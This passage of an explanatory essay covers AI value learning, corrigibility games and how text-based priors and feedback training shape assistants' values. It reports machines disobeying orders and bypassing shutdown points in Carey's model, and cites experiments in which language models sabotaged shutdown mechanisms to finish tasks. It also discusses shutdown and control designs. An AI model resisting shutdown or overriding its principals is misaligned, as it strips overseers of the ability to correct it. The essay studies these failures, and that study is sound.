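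Now suppose the curve is really centred on −1, but the assistant holds the same belief as before because web text overpraised charity. Its calculation doesn't change, so it sends the money and each family loses $10 on average. If it had asked, the families would have refused most of the gifts and lost only $2.31 on average, from the ones they approved by mistake.

A designer might try to keep a machine deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a customer who gave the machine a noisy signal of what the action was worth to them. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give it. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

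This is a good argument against making a learner as doubtful as possible, but a weak defence of a narrow prior learned from text, because a learner's confidence is calibrated only if it allows for the chance that its source misled it. Suppose the assistant gives a 90% probability to the narrow curve centred on +1 and 10% to an equally narrow one centred on −1, in case the text was biased. If the family always decides correctly, the value of asking rises from 4 cents to $1.04, well above the 25-cent cost of a parent's time. With the error-prone family, the assistant would ask only if it put the chance of biased text above 23%.

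Some systems can't represent this kind of doubt because they keep only their single best guess. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each of whom revealed 30 noisy preferences to a machine. They compared a best-guess method, which they treat as equivalent to an ordinary neural network, with three methods that tracked uncertainty. The best-guess machine never deferred, as their theorem predicts for people who make mistakes, while the other three sometimes did. The theorem holds whether or not the best guess is correct. It also suggests that a system acting only on a reward model's single score for each answer would have no reason to ask unless its designers added a measure of uncertainty or a separate rule about when to ask.

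### Orders that a learner can't explain

The off-switch game takes the machine's belief as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that learns what a person values from the person's orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions and sometimes picks a poor one. The machine revises its estimate of the person's values and takes the action that looks best, whether or not the person ordered it.

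If its model of the person is correct, the best learner of this kind does at least as well on average as a machine that follows every order, and better if the person makes mistakes. As it learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Milli and colleagues don't treat disobedience as a fault in itself, because a machine that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders.

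But the results change if the model leaves something out. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions, in which the person's values depended on certain features of each action, and varied how many features the machine knew about. A machine that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases the person would have been better off with a machine that followed every order. A machine with unnecessary features obeyed more than one with the correct set, but it eventually performed as well as possible.

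An example with three options shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. The assistant can give $50, $25 or nothing, and the only feature it knows about is the amount given. Giving $50 is best if the family values each dollar given, and giving nothing is best if each dollar is a burden to them. Giving $25 can at most tie for best, so when the family orders it, the assistant has to treat the order as a mistake and sends $50 or nothing. But the family may have wanted to keep $25 for the grandmother. If the assistant also had a feature for whether at least $25 was left for her care, it could explain the order and would have a reason to follow it.

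A superfluous feature has the opposite effect of a missing one because it gives the assistant more ways to make sense of an order. If the assistant had a feature for whether the gift is an odd number of dollars, it might briefly conclude that the family likes odd numbers. It would still follow the order, and later orders would correct the mistake. The dangerous omissions in a prior drawn from text are therefore the concerns that people seldom write about.

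Whether a learner defers also depends on how it combines orders with its prior. A maximum likelihood learner ignores the prior and adopts whichever values make the person's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that, if there is a limit on how strong those values can be, such a learner follows the person's first order whenever some values in its model would make that order the best choice. A learner that uses a prior may not follow the same order. For example, the assistant with the narrow belief would overrule a refusal if it were free to, because its estimate would still be +0.83.

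The maximum likelihood learner also takes the same actions even if it misjudges how noisy the person's choices are. The same error changes what the learner with a prior does, because that learner relies more on its prior the more error-prone it thinks the person is. A designer who overestimated how often families make mistakes would therefore give a text-based prior too much influence.

Because a maximum likelihood learner ignores the prior, though, it will follow a first order given by accident and get no benefit from anything it has read. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience while the model may be wrong, and they propose a test for missing features based on the result about first orders.

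### A machine with a faulty reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) looked at what happens when a programming error undermines the machine's reason to obey. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of the assistance game.) In his example, the machine can take a safe route, which is worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true.

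There is also a 10% chance that the machine's reward function contains a sign error. A faulty machine calculates that the risky route is worth 2 when θ is 0 and 54 when θ is 1, so it takes this route whatever the person orders and whatever probabilities it assigns to θ. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever they do.

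Carey then let the person order a shutdown partway along the risky route. This didn't help, because the faulty machine calculated that continuing was worth more than stopping. It was uncertain about θ, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but no value of θ gave it a reason to stop.

Building shutdown into the machine did help, because it then obeys the order without first calculating whether to. The person can order the safe route and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. They get 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

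Even this works only if the machine has to pass the point where it can receive the order. When Carey added a path around that point, the faulty machine took it and the average was negative again. Rewarding the machine for shutting down wasn't reliable either. A large reward made sound machines shut down too, so the person gained nothing. A reward equal to what the machine expected to lose by stopping worked if avoiding the button carried a small penalty, but failed if avoiding it carried a small benefit.

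Carey points out that a wrong prior can cause the same failure as a sign error. In the version without a button, a machine with the correct reward function prefers the risky route if it assigns a probability below one in 52 to θ being 1. If it assumes that the person gives a random order one time in a hundred, an order to take the safe route multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by about 200. If the prior probability was below about one in 10,000, the machine still takes the risky route.

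Carey argues that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on an error-free prior, because the button exists for the case where everything else has failed. He prefers a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify. Later proposals have a similar aim. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference ranked above its task reward. Benavoli and colleagues would also give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. Under either scheme, no amount of confidence about what people want from the task can outweigh an order to stop.

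A built-in shutdown protects people only if they know that they need to use it. The household assistant could obey every shutdown order immediately and still send $25 to charity without asking, and the family would find out from the bank statement. The narrow prior took away the assistant's reason to ask, and the shutdown doesn't replace it.

### Whether small models are a fair test

These are all small models with invented payoffs. If the loss in Carey's game were 10 instead of 50, the person could come out ahead by 0.95 on average, even with no shutdown button. Likewise, if the family in the household example made fewer errors, the assistant would have a reason to ask at a narrower standard deviation. None of these examples shows how often a real machine would fail to defer.

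The counterexamples are simple, but one is enough to disprove a guarantee. The theorem that a machine always has a reason to wait for a rational person also comes from a simple game, with one action and one decision, so anybody who dismisses the counterexamples for being simple has to dismiss the theorem as well.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a better reply, which is that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some methods are more fragile than others. This is a fair answer to Carey's sign error, which careful testing might catch. It is less persuasive for a prior drawn from text, which can be wrong even if the programmers make no mistakes.

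Work on larger and newer models hasn't tested this problem, because Laidlaw and colleagues give the machine a correct prior, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that both players know the correct prior, but say this is unlikely to hold in real applications and leave the effect of the prior to future work.

There is some evidence that real language models resist shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of tasks. Most of the models did this more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages. But as Benavoli and colleagues describe the experiments, the models were finishing tasks rather than working out what somebody wanted,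 so the results don't show whether confidence about people's values makes a model less willing to defer.

Garber and colleagues show that knowing less doesn't always make a machine defer more when the machine and the person each know something the other doesn't. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which of two operating systems her computer runs, and only the machine knows which system its deletion code was written for. Code for the old system does little harm on the new one, but code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one. The best plan is for the machine to run old-system code without asking and to ask before running new-system code. This plan is worth 1.75 on average, while asking every time is worth only 1, even though the person is perfectly rational.

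They also prove that giving the machine less information, or the person more, can make the machine defer less often in the best joint plan. The machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. A household assistant loses little by deferring to a family about how much they value a gift, because the family knows more about that. It could lose more when the answer also depends on something only the assistant has checked, such as whether a payment for the grandmother's care is about to leave the account.

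## Why feedback may fail to move a text-based prior

Suppose the household assistant does defer to the family. It asks before every gift, accepts every refusal, and revises its estimate of θ each time. It could still believe for years that the family would welcome the gifts, and it would act on that belief as soon as a parent told it to stop asking permission for small sums.

### How many corrections the text is worth

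Imagine that the assistant treats the text it has read as 10,000 independent reports that the gift is worth +1 to this family, and each refusal as one report that it is worth −1. If all the reports are equally noisy, the best estimate is their average. After n refusals that is

(10,000 − n) / (10,000 + n)

A hundred refusals lower the estimate from 1 to 0.98, and a thousand lower it to 0.82. It reaches zero at the 10,000th refusal, which takes 833 years if the assistant asks once a month.

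The text gets this much weight only because the assistant has misjudged whom the reports describe. Strangers' posts can at best show what families want on average, and this family may be unlike the average. Let τ be the standard deviation of families' values around their average, and s the standard deviation of the noise in one correction. However much the assistant has read, its prior for a single family shouldn't be narrower than τ, so with bell-shaped beliefs the text is worth at most

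s² / τ²

corrections. If s and τ are both 2, that comes to one, and a single refusal cancels everything the assistant has read. If the assistant thinks that families differ by only 0.5, the text is worth 16 corrections, and if it thinks they differ by 0.02, the text is worth 10,000 again. Halving the assumed spread quadruples the number of corrections needed. A language model that makes similar people look too alike, as some of the simulated survey respondents did, would therefore give text too much weight even if it had the averages right.

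### Values with no probability

A very small prior probability is easier to overcome than one might expect. Suppose a refusal is nine times as likely from a family that would regret the gift as from one that would welcome it. If the assistant starts by giving regret a probability of one in a million, seven refusals are enough to make it the likelier explanation, because nine multiplied by itself seven times is about 4.8 million. At one in a trillion, it takes 13. (The 10,000 reports amount to a far more lopsided prior than one in a trillion, which is why they took so long to outweigh.)

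If the probability is zero, no number of refusals is enough, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Few designers would assign a zero on purpose, but they can easily do it by accident when they restrict the range of θ. A designer who finds hardly any posts by people who regretted giving might exclude negative values of θ. Each refusal would then lower the assistant's estimate, but never below zero. After a hundred refusals, the assistant would consider the family almost indifferent and, left to itself, would still send the money, because it would still expect the gift to be worth slightly more than nothing. A designer who checked only that the estimate fell after each refusal would think the learning was working.

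The assistant's single scale from selfish to generous could not represent the duty to the grandmother, so its prior also gave that duty zero probability. This zero is harder to notice because nobody chose a range that excludes the duty.

### Blaming the person for the correction

The assistant can also have the truth in its prior, at a reasonable probability, and still draw the wrong lesson from a refusal. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the family would welcome the gift, and the family refuses three times. If the assistant knows that this family chooses rightly nine times in ten, each refusal divides the odds by nine:

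99 / 9³ = 99 / 729

That is about 1 to 7, so the assistant now thinks that the family would regret the gift.

But suppose the assistant sees an even chance that the family answers at random, in which case it would refuse half the time whatever it wanted. If the family would welcome the gift, the probability of three refusals is

½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.5³ = 0.063

and if the family would regret it, the probability is

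½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.5³ = 0.427

The family's answers are only 6.8 times as likely if it would not welcome the gift as if it would, so the odds in favor of the gift fall from 99 to 1 to about 15 to 1. The assistant is still 94% sure that the family would welcome the gift. It is also 94% sure, up from 50%, that the family answers at random.

Because the parents said no to charity three times, the assistant now treats the family's answers as less reliable on other subjects too, including the grandmother's care. Before the refusals, one answer from the family on a new question would have changed the odds by a factor of about 2.3. Afterwards, it changes them by a factor of 1.1.

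Repeated refusals are evidence against random answering, because people who answer at random seldom refuse many times in a row. The eighth refusal turns the odds against the gift. Repetition doesn't help if the assistant suspects that the family errs consistently in one direction. Suppose it sees an even chance that the family refuses nine times in ten out of habit, as some people do with anything that costs money today. A family with this habit that would welcome the gift refuses as often as one that would regret it, so refusals can never do more than halve the odds that the family would welcome the gift. The table shows these odds under each assumption.

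| Refusals in a row | Right nine times in ten | Even chance of answering at random | Even chance of refusing from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 42 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | 15 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 35 million | 1 to 3.6 | 50 to 1 |

Some families do refuse from habit, and for them the last column is correct. But the even chance was a guess, and web text describes many habits, moods and failures of will that a learner trained on it could use to explain an unwelcome answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because the family's corrections are part of the behaviour that the learner has to explain.

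### From Bayes' rule to a language model's weights

Although language models don't use Bayes' rule, one standard way of training them on feedback has the same form. If π_base(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer, then Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of training as

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where β sets how far the reward can pull the model from its starting point. The starting model takes the place of the prior and the reward takes the place of the likelihood. If the starting model prefers one answer to another by 99 to 1, the reward for the other must be higher by 4.6/β just to make them equally likely. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, although in practice language models give almost everything some probability.

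The reward usually comes from a reward model, which also starts from a language model, so text can bias both parts of the formula.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

Christian and colleagues looked for such a bias in ten leading reward models that anyone can download. Six are built on Meta's Llama language models and four on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each reward model score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two kinds of concern. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", are about achieving one's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", are about relationships.

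When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The average rankings differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

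The difference is one of degree, since the Llama-based models also rated relationships highly. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In an earlier study, Christian and others had noticed a starker difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

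To find the source, Christian and colleagues measured how likely the language models themselves were to produce these words. A small Llama and a small Gemma showed the same split after they were trained to follow instructions, and so did their base models, which had only been through pretraining. The researchers also compared larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned further towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with size.

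They then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it had closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to close most of the gap. Reward models based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons didn't bring them into line with either of the others.

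Another pair of reward models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, still differed strikingly. This is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many comparisons, because the training included a term designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and that term may also have preserved the model's preferences.

Nobody gave the same prompts to a sample of people, so the experiments can't establish whether Llama or Gemma is further from human values, or whether either is far from them. They trace the difference to pretraining, but that includes the developer's choice and filtering of text, the design of the model and the training settings, so web text may or may not be the cause. There is also no sign that the models resist correction on purpose, since the gap is what remained after a mechanical procedure adjusted the weights.

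The comparison would also miss a bias that the models share. If every developer trains on the same exaggerated praise of charity, every reward model will overrate charity by a similar amount, and no gap will appear. Likewise, a closing gap shows that two models' ratings have converged, but the ratings may be no closer to what people want.

Even so, the result is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes feedback can correct a bad start. The 100,000 comparisons closed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, although Christian and colleagues say there is many orders of magnitude more pretraining text than preference data. If each piece of text counted as much as one comparison, the comparisons would have changed almost nothing. A large developer can collect that many, but a family that gave its assistant one comparison a day would need 274 years. However, the 100,000 comparisons covered many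 subjects, and a smaller number directly about love and freedom might have done as much.

### Other evidence that the starting model matters

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a different choice, between honesty and kindness. In the test, somebody has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The study then uses a formula from research on polite speech to estimate how much weight the model gives to informing the baker, to making the baker feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

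Researchers trained models in eight set-ups, combining two starting models (a Qwen and a Llama), two collections of feedback and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The feedback had sensible effects. For example, the collection that stressed truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on informing. But Qwen generally gave more weight to informing than Llama did, whichever feedback it received, and the two profiles didn't converge. As a partial exception, all four models trained with one of the methods ended up projecting a similar balance between honesty and kindness to the listener.

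Both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the lasting difference between them could come partly from their developers' earlier feedback. Murthy and colleagues also trained on each collection only once, and more passes might have brought the models closer together.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect in how reward models ranked answers to 977 prompts. Regardless of their training data, reward models ranked answers written by their own starting model, or by one from the same family, slightly higher than other reward models did. This is a preference for a kind of writing, though, and doesn't replicate the finding about love and freedom. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced language models' cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning and decision-making, mainly to pretraining and to a small extent to chance variation in training.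 *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internals and found that they already represented moral concepts after pretraining, and that later training selectively altered these representations but didn't create them. A model can represent fairness without favouring it, so this result doesn't show how firmly pretraining fixes a model's values.

None of these comparisons isolates the text, because models from different developers differ in many ways at once. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed only the text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same web pages, but for some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. When given a choice between a good and a bad action, the model with no added documents chose the bad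 action 45% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time.

All the models then went through the same further training, with more than two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without added documents still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples. So the effect of a difference in the text can persist through a large amount of later training. However, the later training didn't target this effect, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and seeking power.

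However, the model that had read extra stories of badly behaved AI started out worst, at 51%, but did better after the later training than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily in a model that has seen plenty of it. If this also applies to what a model learns about people's values, a model that has read a lot of insincere praise could be easier to correct than one that has read little. But Tice and colleagues tested beliefs about how an AI assistant behaves, and beliefs about what families want might respond differently.

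### When later training overrides earlier values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for the optimistic view. It followed four language models through training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether to stop immigration. Another model classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model imitated conversations from a collection called WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model instead imitated a collection called Alpaca, it became more supportive and hardly more neutral. Both collections quickly changed the model's initial stances, though neither was meant to teach values.

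The next stage, in which models learn from comparisons between answers, barely changed those stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two popular collections of comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same stance and differed in things like tone and length, so the models could learn little from them about which stance to take. This may also be part of why Christian and colleagues needed so many comparisons, if few of them set agency against communion.

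Bhatia and colleagues then wrote comparisons in which the two answers took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, increased support for immigration by 53 points when the model already leaned that way. When the comparisons favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Another method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), hardly changed the model, probably because it penalises departures from the starting point. A weaker penalty allowed somewhat larger shifts, so the developer's choice of penalty partly determines how strongly a model's earlier values persist.

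Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily training can undo a model's existing preference. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They made 11 versions of one Llama model with different political leanings by varying the share of each party's answers in the training examples from 0% to 100%. They then trained each version again on new mixtures and recorded how evenly its answers divided between the parties.

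A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the political leaning in every case. Even the most partisan models became balanced when somewhere between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. With DPO, a balanced set of comparisons left the models close to where they had started. A strongly partisan model became neutral only when a clear majority of the comparisons favoured the other party. A designer who gathered ordinary feedback equally from both sides would therefore leave most of the original bias in place.

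Some training sequences that included a third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), could not make certain versions neutral with any mixture. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. If nearly all the answers are the same, there is little to compare. For example, if a model gives the other party's answer once in a thousand attempts and training draws eight attempts per question, that answer will appear for fewer than 1% of questions. On the rest, the model learns nothing from the feedback.

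Liu and colleagues instilled these leanings with a few thousand examples at the end of training, whereas values from pretraining come from far more text and may be harder to remove. The timing of that text also matters. When Tice and colleagues added a much smaller set of documents about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of the initial training, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after later training. A model trained on about ten times as many such documents, spread throughout the initial training, did so 13.2% of the time. The calculation with 10,000 reports gives every report equal weight regardless of when it arrives. Language models seem to give more weight to the text they are trained on last, and developers normally put feedback last.

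Almost all of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards. However, Bhatia and colleagues mention a later post in which Engels and others report that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Gemini, Google's family of large commercial models.

A correction that succeeds may still not last. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, interference such as manipulative prompts changed models' answers more readily when later training had reversed their leaning than when they had leaned the same way throughout. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They compare a model to springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring and so stretches less under the same pull. On this account, if the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the feedback,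 a little further training on something else would disturb what the model learned from feedback about 10,000 times as much as what it learned from text.

In the paper's experiments, models that developers had trained to behave well lost that behaviour quickly under further training, then changed much more slowly as they neared their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data. The theorem treats all the data as if the model had learned it together, which isn't how developers train models, so the ratio of 10,000 shouldn't be taken literally. But the direction of the effect would matter to the household. If a developer updated the assistant to read a new bank's statements, the family's corrections could fade while the favourable view of charity it had learned from web text remained.

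## Building a prior that feedback can overrule

The household assistant needed 833 years of refusals because it counted 10,000 posts by strangers as 10,000 reports about one family. A designer could correct the posts, give them less weight, or look for signs that the resulting prior is wrong. Most of these methods come from polling and medical statistics, where researchers often have to combine a large, doubtful dataset with a small, good one.

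### Reweighting the text

Post-stratification sorts people into groups and weights each group by its share of the population. The calculation that lowered the estimate of approval from 62% to 46% was a simple example. The method addresses the over-representation of some groups and languages, but not the other three biases. For example, if a family overstates its generosity in a post, changing the post's weight doesn't correct the overstatement.

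Bradley (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples*, sets out what the adjustment requires. The researcher has to work out why some people respond and others don't, find traits that fully explain any link between responding and the view in question, and know those traits for both the respondents and the whole population. In 2016, white Americans without college degrees were less likely to answer polls and more likely to support Donald Trump, but many pollsters didn't weight by education because it had mattered little before. In 2020, people who voted early were more likely to answer polls and tended to be stronger Democrats. One late poll put Joe Biden 17 points ahead in Wisconsin, which he won by 0.6 points.

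Web pages rarely record their authors' schooling or income, so a designer would have to guess these traits. Even with perfect records, reweighting reduces precision. In the earlier example, group A wrote 80% of the text but made up 40% of the population. Among 1,000 writers, each of the 800 in A would count as half a person and each of the 200 in B as three people. By a standard formula, the reweighted sample is only about as precise as an evenly weighted one of 500.

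If the 200 writers in B differ from the people in B who never write, reweighting triples the writers' influence without making them more typical of B. Bradley notes that researchers can rarely verify that they chose the right traits, since they would need answers from the people who didn't answer. Reweighting also can't recover the duty to the grandmother, because a count of zero stays zero under any weight.

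### Discounting the text

The power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, weakens old data before combining it with new data. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

P(θ | text, answers) ∝ P(θ) × P(text | θ)ᵃ × P(answers | θ)

At a = 1 the text has full weight, and at a = 0 it has none. If the assistant's 10,000 reports are equally noisy, with bell-shaped errors, a power of 0.001 gives them the weight of

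10,000 × 0.001 = 10 reports

After n refusals the estimate is now (10 − n)/(10 + n), so it reaches zero after ten months.

A discount partly protects against all four biases, because it works the same way whatever caused the error. But it doesn't correct any of them, and the assistant's first guess is still +1. It also weakens what the text gets right, such as how much parents care about their children's health.

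A designer could instead keep ten of the posts and delete the rest. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) shows that discounting the whole collection predicts better, because an average of 10,000 posts has much less random error than an average of ten.

Several recent papers apply the idea to the output of AI models. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats a model's predictions as data and raises their likelihood to a small power. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a wider family of priors made of imaginary observations, with a single setting for their strength. In *Foundation Priors*, Misra (2025) argues that generated answers should get less than full weight because a model can easily produce enough of them to overwhelm any real data. Misra adds that people reword a prompt until the answers look reasonable, which selects for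 answers that match their existing beliefs. A designer who expects families to be generous may therefore get almost any model to produce a prior that favors generosity.

In the clearest test so far, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen a language model's stated ranges about sixteenfold before their system learned quickly from people's choices on uncontroversial topics such as trains and beer. Widening a bell curve that much is the same as raising it to a power of about 0.004.

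It's harder to discount a language model's weights directly. In the formula for training on rewards, raising the starting model's probabilities to the power of 0.1 would shrink a preference of 99 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which a small reward could reverse. But it would also weaken the model's preference for grammatical sentences over nonsense in the same way. A designer would have to separate the model's assumptions about charity from its knowledge of English, or build an explicit prior from its answers.

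Grünwald and van Ommen, whose simulated learner favoured ever more complicated curves, proposed choosing the power from the data. Their Safe Bayesian method tries several powers, has the learner predict each data point from the earlier ones, and keeps the power with the lowest total error. In their simulations it tended to choose a small power when ordinary updating was going wrong. But the method can't detect biased text by having the learner predict more of the same text. The assistant that settled on 80% of families being glad predicted the posts almost perfectly, so the method would not have discounted them. It would be useful here only if the learner had to predict real families' decisions.

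### Modelling the writer

A discount applies equally to a boast and a confession. An observation model that includes the writer's audience and motive can distinguish them, and can shift the centre of the prior as well as change its width. In the earlier example, a favourable public post quadrupled the odds that its writer would be glad of the gift. If 90% of the glad families and 5% of the others would write the same thing on an anonymous forum, a post there would multiply the odds by 18.

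This approach addresses exaggeration and moral performance. It also addresses fiction, since a novelist has a different purpose from somebody describing her own family. People do something similar when they take advice. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites findings that people trust research less when they learn it was privately funded, and that a Bayesian model of the adviser's mind best captures how far people follow advice. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) calls this skill vigilance, and suggests that language models lack it when they agree with whatever a user believes.

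One way to build such a prior into training is to label the text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) scored every sentence in a training set for qualities such as offensiveness and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned from all the sentences but wrote its own text after a "good" marker. Its average score for toxic language was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way. Adding the labels throughout training worked better than adding them only for the last tenth. A designer could instead label text as a diary, public post or novel, then draw the prior from what the model writes after the diary label.

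However, the models were tiny, and the labels concerned offensive language, personal details and the layout of computer code. Software can recognise these from the sentence alone, which often isn't possible with a neighbour's motive.

A language model may be too charitable when it judges motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models explaining a whistleblower's behaviour rated the whistleblower higher on duty and concern for others than people did, and lower on self-interest and intent to harm. They used simple classifiers to read the models' internal states. The low ratings for bad motives matched weak internal signals, so they did not understate what the models represented internally, but the ratings for good motives were higher than the internal signals. Wu and Shi could raise the ratings for bad motives to the human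 level by adjusting the internal states, but the rating for duty came down only after the other ratings had overshot.

People may be too cynical about whistleblowers, so the human ratings don't prove an error. But if the assistant is too charitable in the same way, it will discount public praise too little. Suppose it assumes that only 5 of the 60 reluctant families would praise giving in public, when 15 would. After a favourable post, it would then be 89% sure that the family would be glad of the gift, when it should be 73% sure.

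### Adding data from outside the text

Surveys can reach people who don't write, and records of behaviour can show what people choose when they have to give something up. Spangher and colleagues' 2026 collection of 317 million judgements records real decisions, including votes, accepted papers and merged code, so it helps address the gap between what people say and what they choose. But most of these decisions come from people who are active online, and a vote for a joke reveals little about a family's budget. A designer would still need a separate survey of the groups that web text leaves out.

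Such a survey is expensive, because people missing from web text may also be hard to interview. Bradley cites the polling organisation Pew Research, whose telephone surveys got answers from 37% of the people it tried to reach in 1997 and 6% in 2018. Bradley proposes predicting during a survey who will fail to respond, and changing the invitations accordingly.

New data only helps if the old data isn't given too much weight. Suppose a designer surveys 500 families at random and finds that 46% would be glad of the gift, while the estimate from a billion writers is 52.6%. If the assistant pools everyone at equal weight, its estimate stays at 52.6%. If it counts the writers as 57 people, their effective sample size under Meng's formula, the estimate falls to 46.7%.

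People would still exaggerate in their survey answers, and bank records would still depend on defaults and habits. A survey also covers only what its designers think to ask. An open question such as "What would you have spent this money on?" is more likely to reveal the grandmother's care than a list of charities is.

### Making room for more values

The remedy for an unwritten concern is to give the model more dimensions of value than it seems to need, because extra features did much less harm than missing ones in simulations by Milli and colleagues. The household assistant could have separate dimensions for the amount given, care of relatives, privacy, reputation, and anything else that people or a language model can suggest.

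A new dimension has to start with a wide prior, because web text may contain little evidence about it. If a designer fits all the dimensions to web text, the prior for the care of grandmothers may be narrow and centred near zero, because few posts mention such care in connection with charity. The assistant would then treat each objection as noise, even though it has the right dimension.

That uncertainty increases the learner's prediction error. Reznik uses a standard result that each unknown a learner starts out vague about adds roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of observations to its total error. With 100 answers from the family, one unneeded dimension makes the learner give those answers about a tenth of the probability it otherwise would. Ten such dimensions would make it learn slowly.

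Adding dimensions to the family also protects only against omissions that somebody thought of. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason about all possible worlds and values. Designers will have to take shortcuts, any of which may leave out something important.

### Testing for a missing value

Milli and colleagues propose a test for such omissions. It relies on maximum likelihood learners, which ignore the prior and obey the first order they receive if their model can explain it. The machine obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether a maximum likelihood learner that had seen only that order would have obeyed it too. If the answer is yes for nearly all the orders, the machine starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise, it keeps obeying.

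An assistant that knows only about the amount given can't explain an order to give $25 when it could also give $50 or nothing. If the family orders $25 in three of its first ten decisions, only seven orders fit the assistant's model, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, a machine that checked its model this way served the person better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

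The test examines orders one at a time, so it can miss a pattern across them. A family might give $50 in most months but nothing when the grandmother needs extra care. Each order fits a model that includes only the amount given, because giving $50 is best if the family likes giving and giving nothing is best if it doesn't. The assistant would therefore pass the test even if its model left out the grandmother's needs.

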